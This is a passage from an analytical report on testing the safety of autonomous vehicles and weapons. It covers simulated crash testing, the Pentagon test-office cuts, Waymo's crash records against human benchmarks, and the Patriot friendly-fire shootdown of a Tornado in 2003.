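| Simulated German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
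| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the last two rows, a real Lincoln sedan drove on the tracks while a simulator added virtual traffic around it. The figures for ordinary traffic in those rows are presumably calculated, because 25 million tests are too many to run with a real car.

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 tests with trained traffic and once in 6.3 million with ordinary traffic. Trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent, but it made testing only 2,100 times as fast because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

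The evidence for the speed-up within simulation is strong. The team ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and found that the crash rate, crash types and impact speeds matched the weighted results from the trained traffic. The method also worked on a second model of car without retraining. When the network learned only from traffic it was generating itself, the method gave a crash rate that was too low, so its accuracy depends heavily on how the network is trained.

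The track results are less convincing. A type of crash that occurred in one of every 200 tests with trained traffic would more likely than not be missing from a series of 117. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with their own simulation of ordinary traffic. That simulation varies the other vehicles and the road layout but doesn't yet vary factors such as the weather, although they say the method could be extended to do so.

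*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method as evidence that a learning program can actively search for a car's failures. It notes that reinforcement learning for driving still suffers from unsafe exploration and infrequent feedback, and proposes a continuous measure of risk to give the program more guidance.

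### Scenarios and standards

Developers also use scenario-based testing, which puts a car through a chosen set of typical and dangerous situations instead of counting miles. A tester might simulate a child running out from behind a parked van, and repeat the test at different speeds and distances. This is a good way to find faults, but testers can't use it to estimate a crash rate unless they also know how often each situation occurs on the road.

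The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system's design or sensors can't cope with a situation, even though nothing has broken. UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe.

### What a simulation leaves out

A simulator includes only the causes of failure that somebody has modelled. Suppose it omits loose cables, overheating computers and outdated maps, and these cause a fifth of a car's real crashes. The estimated crash rate will then settle at 80% of the true rate however many trips the simulator runs, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would appear 20% safer.

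Simulated sensors are another source of error. They may not reproduce dirt on a camera lens, direct sun, or the reflections from rain and exhaust that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can pick up. Some simulations skip the sensors entirely and give the driving software the exact position of every nearby object, so they test how the car plans its route but not whether it can detect those objects. Even in the Michigan track tests, the surrounding vehicles were virtual, so the car's own radar had nothing solid to detect. Simulation can also make software look less capable than it is, because software trained on real images may fail on artificial ones that it would never meet on the road.

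To measure the gap between simulation and reality, testers have to run the same situations in both and compare the results. The 234 million tests by Feng and colleagues compare one simulation with another, so they don't measure this gap. Comparing crash rates directly would take tens of millions of miles of real driving, as RAND's figures for reported crashes show. Near misses and hard braking are more common, so developers can check those with fewer miles. A simulator's accuracy on near misses is some reason to trust it on crashes, but near misses and crashes may have different causes.

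Importance sampling can't help with situations that nobody thought of, because it works only if the simulator gives every possible crash some chance of happening. Recordings of real traffic help because they include odd events that no programmer would have invented, but they accumulate only as fast as real vehicles run into such events.

### Weapons on test ranges

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the main types of weapons testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025):

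- developmental testing, in which contractors and government engineers examine the design before production or deployment
- operational testing, in which government testers check whether the weapon works in realistic conditions before full-rate production
- live-fire testing, in which they measure how much damage a weapon does and how well military equipment survives attack

On a range, testers can place targets, record what the weapon does and keep people away for safety. But the range then has none of the civilians whom an autonomous weapon must avoid, so testers have to represent them with dummies and empty vehicles.

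Testers also have few weapons to fire. Initial operational tests traditionally use weapons from the first, small production run. If a programme can spare 20 missiles and all 20 attack the right object, testers can claim only that the error rate is below about 14%, using the failure-free formula. They can get more data by carrying a missile under an aircraft and letting its sensor search for targets without launching it. This tests target recognition many times with one missile, but it does not test the final attack.

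Most of the evidence about rare errors therefore has to come from simulation. The live shots serve partly to check the simulator, but they aren't a very sensitive check. Suppose the simulator predicts that the weapon will hit 95% of its targets, but the true figure is 85%. The weapon still has about a 40% chance of hitting at least 18 out of 20 targets, and that result would give testers little reason to doubt the simulator.

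### Opponents who adapt

Importance sampling requires a figure for how often each situation occurs in reality. This figure is available for traffic but not for combat, because an enemy will study a weapon's weaknesses and exploit them, which other drivers don't usually do to a car.

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object in 0.1% of ordinary engagements but in 20% of engagements where the enemy uses a certain decoy. If testers assume that decoys appear in 1% of engagements, they will estimate an overall error rate of about 0.3%. Once the enemy notices that the decoy works and uses it in half of engagements, the rate rises to about 10%. More range testing could not have corrected the testers' 1% assumption, because the enemy decides how often to use the decoy.

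Testers can report the two error rates separately and let commanders judge how likely decoys are. They can also have a team play the enemy and look for ways to fool the weapon. This seems better than relying on an average, but the result depends on how inventive the team is, and a real enemy may have years to find a method the team missed.

### Testing AI in the US Air Force

At the Air Force's request, a committee of the US National Academies studied how the service tests systems that use AI. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), credits the Air Force with 75 years of rigorous testing of aircraft and weapons, and says the engineering principles behind that record still apply. For AI, though, the committee found mostly improvised methods that differed from project to project. The service had not yet bought modern AI through a major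 acquisition programme, and its AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes and upgrades to existing systems.

The committee argued that AI blurs the line between developmental and operational testing. Developers may keep retraining the software after troops start using it, so testing has to continue too. Experience with Project Maven, the programme that analyses drone video, showed that models need retraining when conditions change. The committee also said that testers often struggle to know what requirements to test against, because the software's behaviour is statistical and may shift as it takes in new data.

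The committee recommended that the Air Force put a senior official with real authority in charge of AI testing, and it stressed that fielded systems need instruments to record how their performance changes. It also found that the service had no standard, repeatable way to measure how well people and machines work together. The committee concluded that the Air Force would be unable to adopt AI successfully without much better testing.

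Commercial AI companies' testing methods don't transfer easily to military systems. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), who include a member of the Pentagon's operational test office, point out that one organization develops a military AI system and a separate government organization tests it. Many research methods for testing AI are inadequate in that arrangement, perhaps because they require access to the model and its training data.

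The 2025 GAO audit covered weapons of all kinds and compared Pentagon test policy with the practice of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, ask users for feedback and use digital twins, detailed computer models of a particular product. Pentagon policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the policies that govern most weapons spending largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter dated 12 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of them.

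### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to give an independent opinion on whether new weapons work. The armed services run the tests, and the office approves the operational test plans for major programmes and judges the results.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30. It had 126 authorized posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work that the law did not require and save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts.

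GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganization, shows that the office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The number of programmes per authorized civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

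Hegseth's order also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organization that managed its test data. Staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. One of the two directorates the office closed had covered emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

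The office gives the least attention to programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110. Staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Autonomous weapons could miss some of these tests if the services used the fast track to get them into use quickly.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Defense News notes that GAO did not identify a case where this had happened. Much of GAO's evidence comes from interviews with staff of the office that lost the posts. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. Hegseth openly accepts part of the trade-off, saying in a November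 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He argues that troops are also in danger when they wait years for a better weapon. This argument is harder to accept for autonomous weapons, because rare errors may not show up until after long testing.

In the 2026 defence authorization act, Congress told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, but the deadline passed and the office had still not delivered it by May 2026. In June the office was still analysing its workload.

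The Pentagon also lacks staff for AI oversight. In February 2026, its division for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to a GAO audit described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 remained unfinished in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. When GAO published the audit in October 2026, the Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give the council a charter.

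Outsiders now find it harder to follow the results of weapons tests. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The Pentagon said it did so to protect operational security. On 17 August the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site but no longer linked, and published copies.

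## Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles on public roads for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Nearly all the evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars crash and injure people less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The size of the difference depends a good deal on which human drivers are used for comparison, and researchers can't yet tell from the records whether the cars kill fewer people.

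### Building the comparison

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles driven for each, and these figures come from different sources.

The data on driverless crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, covers crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment then brought the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports of crashes involving human drivers.

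The order does not require companies to report mileage, but Waymo voluntarily publishes its rider-only miles, which are those driven with no human driver in the vehicle. For human drivers, researchers take crash data from state police records and mileage from government traffic statistics.

Researchers then try to match the human crash data to the conditions in which the driverless cars drove. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years the main studies cover, so they remove freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. They also use human data from the same cities, because crash rates vary widely from place to place.

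Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look nearly 80% worse.

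NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes and well over half of property-damage-only crashes are never reported to the police. To allow for this, researchers can either raise the crash figure for human drivers or remove minor incidents from the figure for driverless cars. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes. If 32% of these crashes go unreported, the true number is 1/0.68 times the recorded one, or about 47% higher.

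### The peer-reviewed study

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analyses 56.7 million rider-only miles driven up to the end of January 2025. It is Waymo's own research, published in a peer-reviewed journal. It sorts crashes into 11 types and compares the rate of each with a human benchmark for the same kinds of vehicle, road and place.

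The largest reduction was at intersections, where two-vehicle crashes that injured anyone were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Two-vehicle intersection crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also less frequent by statistically significant amounts, as were secondary crashes, where an earlier collision leads to another. No crash type was significantly more frequent.

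The 96% reduction in intersection crashes means that the cars probably avoid many crashes that other drivers would have caused, as well as causing fewer themselves. The study counts every crash, whoever caused it. If one driver is to blame in a typical two-car crash, a car that never caused a crash but never avoided one caused by someone else would reduce its crashes by only about half.

### The figures to June 2026

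Waymo updates the comparison on its public website, the Safety Impact hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The hub shows its 95% confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table can be calculated from the crash counts by treating the human rate as exact.

| Crashes over the same distance | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
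|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The top row has the widest interval because it is based on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to classify serious injuries, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. One more serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%, so a few missing reports would not change this figure much.

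The extra miles have also made the breakdown by crash type more precise:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
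| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. They have fallen by close to half, as one would expect if Waymo's cars hardly ever ran into anyone but other drivers ran into them as often as before. A car can do little about a driver behind it who isn't looking, but braking suddenly could make these crashes more common.

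In August 2026, a driver in Denver hit a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped, empty Waymo. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, both human drivers said that the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. The company said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely. The citation settles legal fault, but it is still hard to judge whether an average human would have braked where the Waymo did.

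Police records leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo does the same for its own cars, which keeps the comparison even. As a result, neither set of figures includes vehicles that cause others to collide without being hit themselves.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published an independent comparison of driverless and human crash figures. They accounted for unreported crashes by reducing the driverless figure instead of raising the human one.

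The team started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. The team then dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

The three researchers read the descriptions of the 736 crashes and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each one to the police if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%). As a check, they searched the reports for mentions of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

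The judgement is subjective, but simpler rules also have problems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that used a language model to classify the federal reports, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party was. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is a weaker sign of a severe crash for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car.

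Waymo's cars had 64 of the reportable crashes in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
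| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The overall human rate gives Los Angeles more weight than its share of Waymo's miles would. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's miles there barely changes the reduction, which becomes 67%.

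Estimates for individual cities are much less certain. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes and is consistent with a rate anywhere from almost 90% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports on its hub that injury crashes there were 84% below the benchmark. In San Francisco, the interval based on 25 crashes runs from roughly 4% to 58% below the human rate, so the improvement is probably real but may be small.

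Waymo's cars were in injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the 40% difference could be due to chance. They had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate predicts, but too few to show whether the rates differ. The uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

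The institute's results and Waymo's cover the same fleet over overlapping periods. Both use the federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage, and the hub's total includes the miles in both published studies. Their agreement shows that the result holds under a different method of counting, but it is not a replication with independent data.

### San Francisco and the choice of benchmark

In the institute's study, San Francisco had the smallest reduction in reportable crashes of Waymo's large cities, at 35%. On Waymo's hub, it has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. The figures differ partly because the institute's 35% includes reportable crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figures imply a reduction of about 76%.

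Most of the remaining difference comes from the crash rates used for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark would be about 4.6, still more than three times the institute's.

Geography probably explains much of the remaining difference. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then drove mostly in the city of San Francisco. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Dense city streets have more crashes, so this raises the benchmark. Waymo's method seems the better match in principle, since a robotaxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But it relies on detailed estimates of where people drive, which are harder to make for small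 areas than for whole regions.

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human-driver benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A city's percentage reduction therefore depends as much on its human drivers, and how Waymo measures their injury rate, as on the robotaxis.

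Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, 47% below even the least favourable human benchmark, the institute's uncorrected figure. The comparison is rough because the years and the definitions of an injury crash differ. It is also biased against Waymo, because the benchmark leaves out injuries that human drivers never reported.

### Deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles (2.71 × 1.09 ≈ 3). Westword had counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, which at first glance suggests that the cars have been no safer than human drivers.

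Nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of the three crashes. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, once in standstill traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a parking lot. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against an empty Waymo.

The comparison of three with three also mixes units, because the national figure counts deaths and the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes involving a Waymo car. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but puts two vehicles in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over their 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

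Three is half of six, but counts this small vary a lot by chance, so the 95% interval runs from about 90% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to almost 50% more.

One could instead count only the fatal crashes that Waymo caused, of which there are apparently none. At the national death rate, the failure-free test requires 275 million miles, and Waymo has almost reached that. But the human figure would then also have to leave out crashes that other people caused. If human drivers are to blame for half of the fatal crashes they are in, they would have caused about three over this distance, and equally dangerous robotaxis would have about a 5% chance of causing none. That is encouraging, but it depends on a guess about blame, and Waymo changed its software many times over those miles.

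Assigning blame also takes time. In July 2026, a Waymo was in a crash near downtown Los Angeles that sent at least two people to hospital. Waymo said a sedan traveling at 47 to 50 miles per hour hit a pedestrian, swerved into the oncoming lane and struck the robotaxi. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple people injured in collision involving Waymo near downtown Los Angeles* (2026) reported that police were still investigating and that the cause remained unclear.

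Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate figure for them. It points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results have the usual weaknesses of simulation. The drop in serious injuries is better evidence about deaths, since the two often have the same causes, but it is still indirect.

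By RAND's 2016 formula, a fleet whose true death rate was half that of human drivers would have to drive about 1.1 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that its rate was lower. That is roughly four times the distance Waymo has driven.

### Company data

Waymo wrote the peer-reviewed study, runs the hub and supplies the mileage, which is a reason for caution. The company replies that anyone can download the data and match its crashes to the federal reports, and that NHTSA can act against a company that files incorrectly. It also cites work with the insurer Swiss Re on 25 million miles of driving, in which property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers.

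The IIHS study removes part of the problem because outsiders chose the method and judged the crashes. But they still had to rely on Waymo's mileage data and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote, and Teoh and Kidd had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

Jang's preprint indicates how company descriptions of crashes can mislead. Federal forms record where each vehicle was damaged, and in 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The language model recognized seven of these from the descriptions alone. Jang suggests that the model followed the operators' framing, even though its instructions were to use the points of contact. Three human readers might do better, but they read the same kind of text.

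Errors of this sort would have to be very large to cancel the result, and nothing suggests that they are. Waymo's rate would match the human one only if about 203 of its 372 driverless incidents were reportable, instead of the 64 the institute found, or if Waymo had driven 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it claimed.

### Which human drivers, and which roads

Teoh and colleagues warn that a vehicle is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver in a new car is a tougher standard, and arguably the right one for someone choosing between a robotaxi and a ride from a friend.

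Nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers cover, so researchers use the average instead. Two other benchmarks are partial substitutes. The Swiss Re work also compared Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars that had a safety driver on board with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and found that the two groups crashed about as often. The driverless record at that time, about one million Waymo miles, was too short to prove much.

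The average driver is still the right benchmark for estimating how a city's crashes change when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. That average should include drunk drivers, because they are part of ordinary driving.

Waymo's crash record may also look better because its cars drive easier routes. Researchers exclude freeways from both the Waymo and human data, so freeways don't distort the comparison, but the results don't cover freeway safety. Waymo's cities also get very little snow. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' reportable crashes. Police records lack a speed limit for about a quarter of the human drivers' crashes, but the difference may mean Waymo uses slower streets, where crashes do less harm.

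Other differences could bias the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than humans do, the benchmark is too low. The mileage data do not include the time of day, so nobody can correct for this.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the institute's reportable crashes were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If crashes of empty Waymos had involved injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

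Jang looked at the same issue across all companies. Among crashes above a certain severity, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car carried passengers, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

Crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is Waymo's best reply to the objection that injuries fell only because its cars sometimes drive empty, since its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Even if empty cars explain part of the drop in injuries, having fewer people at risk is a real benefit.

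Empty driving is also a drawback because it adds traffic. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel its safety gains. This understates its case, because if robotaxis crash 80% less per mile, each human-driven mile they replace would have to become more than five robotaxi miles before crashes increased. But the argument fails for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or walked.

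### Remote assistance

Waymo's remote staff give its cars information about unusual scenes, so the crash figures reflect the performance of the cars and the staff together. Pedestrians' safety depends on that combined performance, but the figures don't show how well the software would drive alone, or what would happen if the fleet grew faster than the staff.

Waymo says remote help has always been part of the design, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The federal crash file is of little use for checking how much the cars depend on remote help, because it does not separate remote assistance from remote driving and companies fill in the form differently. Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, recorded a remote operator.

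Remote staff also make mistakes. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on because an agent had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. It also reports that Waymos stalled at dead traffic lights during a San Francisco blackout a month earlier. At least 63 had to be retrieved by hand, and one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. A stalled car can do harm without a collision, and crash rates would not include most of that harm.

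### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymos repeatedly failed to do so during 2025. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

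NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo said it had updated the software on all affected vehicles by November, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 of them. A recall of this kind is a legal notice of a defect that is repaired with a software update.

In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing 2,895 vehicles to see whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is conducting a separate investigation.

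The review does not establish that the repair failed. Waymo drove almost 215 million of its 271 million miles between February 2025 and June 2026, and a growing fleet meets more school buses. People also look harder for violations once they have heard of them. A fair test would compare the number of violations per stopped bus before and after the update. Still, there should have been very few violations after the update if it had worked as intended. The absence of citations since March is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because somebody has to see a violation and act on it before a citation is issued.

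Crash statistics don't count dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. If a car passes a hundred stopped school buses without hitting a child, the extra miles very slightly lower its crash rate. Even a serious fault can have little effect on a rate averaged over 271 million miles if it occurs only in rare situations.

HeadTopics reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded road although its system had detected that the water might be too deep, and that Waymos entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks. The hub also combines every software version Waymo has used. The company correctly says that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes for reliable statistics, but for the same reason, a bad version might not show up in the combined figure.

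### Other companies

Waymo's results cannot be extended to the rest of the industry. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including crashes with a human supervisor on board. These counts are hard to interpret without mileage, since ten crashes would be a good record over 20 million miles but a terrible one over 200,000. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates because companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage.

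The reports do show how the crashes happened. The researchers judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With only 41 crashes for Cruise and 64 for Waymo, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Jang's study compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have rather than how often they crash, so it doesn't need mileage data. It uses 576 crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. After removing minor incidents, Jang found that the share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars was between a fifth and a little over half of the share among human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the share was between a quarter and a half of the human share. Driverless cars rear-ended other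 vehicles about an eighth as often as they were rear-ended. The ratio was similar without the largest operator, though with a wide margin of error.

That is mild evidence that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. But a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of crash types, so the method cannot measure how safe each company's cars are.

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Its US crash reports go into the same federal file, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage figures. The US order does not cover Chinese companies' rides in China. A comparable study there would need the operators' mileage, a rule requiring them to report crashes, and a benchmark from the Chinese cities where they drive. Teoh and colleagues want the United States to require operators to report mileage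 by month and place, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

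## Combat records and inquiries into weapons that engage targets automatically

No armed force appears to publish data on its weapons comparable to Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The public evidence on the wartime use of weapons that engage targets automatically consists mainly of accident inquiries, press reports, and claims by people who build or use them. An inquiry can show in detail how one attack went wrong, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many attacks went right.

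### Why the data are thin

Much of the evidence is secret. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its study of the Patriot air defence system but classified the full report. Publication can also be slow. According to the British parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, an inquiry into friendly fire on a Royal Marines landing craft was complete by December 2003, but the final report did not come out until February 2006.

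Armed forces rarely say how many times a weapon has engaged a target, and even lists of accidents are unreliable. An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that accidental shootdowns are rare and that the last one before December 2024 happened in 1988. He presumably meant shootdowns by US Navy ships, because US Army Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Outsiders also seldom know what the human operator did. A Patriot crew can approve each launch or let the system fire by itself unless someone stops it, and a report that "a Patriot shot down an aircraft" could describe either case.

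### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot combines a radar, computers and missile launchers to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which then bombed a radar.

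The first shootdown is the best documented. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence for the night of 22 March:

1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers a radio challenge with a code, and found it working. It later failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
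2. On its way back from Iraq, the Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path now matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
3. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight towards them. The system challenged the aircraft's IFF and got no reply.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

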